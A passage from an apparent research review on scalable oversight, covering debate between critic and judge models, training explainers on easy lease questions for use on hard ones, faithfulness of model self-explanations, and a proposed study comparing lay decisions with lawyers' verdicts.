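Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers could leave out the rebuttals. However, the gain depends on the set-up. In the first pairing, it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and to 3.3 points with the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters.

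Developers who use debate still need some known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking this on the intended kind of question before using the verdicts as rewards. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they adopted many of its mistakes. If a critic regularly overlooks one kind of error, the resulting labels will be systematically wrong. The researchers did not train a model on the verdicts, and they call success in subjects without checkable answers an untested hypothesis.

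### Training on easy questions

Developers could also train an explainer on questions whose correct answers are easy to get, then use it on questions whose answers are hard to get. For example, they might train it on short leases with a clear pet clause, then use it on long leases with conflicting clauses. This takes almost no extra work, but the explainer may learn habits that only work on easy questions. If the AI is nearly always right about short leases, the explainer gets little practice at revealing the AI's mistakes, which will be more common on long leases.

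Evidence is mixed on whether training models on easy problems makes them better at hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one study in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, and another in which it brought only minimal gains. Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations from models trained on easy questions help people decide about hard ones.

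Recent studies of explanations have tested other kinds of transfer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) measures whether one model's reasoning guides other models as intended, and warns that models may share a bias towards a particular explanation. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to explain how they had classified a text. Training them to name the important words also made their explanations more faithful on other classification tasks, but training them to blank out words or write an altered text did not reliably do so. The form of an explanation may therefore affect how well training transfers.

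Liang and colleagues found some transfer of honesty. After their model was trained only on the shopping task, its average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while with ordinary RLHF it was 0.43. These tests covered different subjects, not harder versions of the shopping task, and they measured the model's answers instead of readers' decisions.

A direct test would be to train an explainer on leases that any careful reader can judge, then give its explanations of difficult leases to people without legal training and compare their decisions with lawyers' verdicts. The lawyers would need to label only the difficult leases. At the prices assumed above, three opinions on each of 200 leases would cost $30,000.
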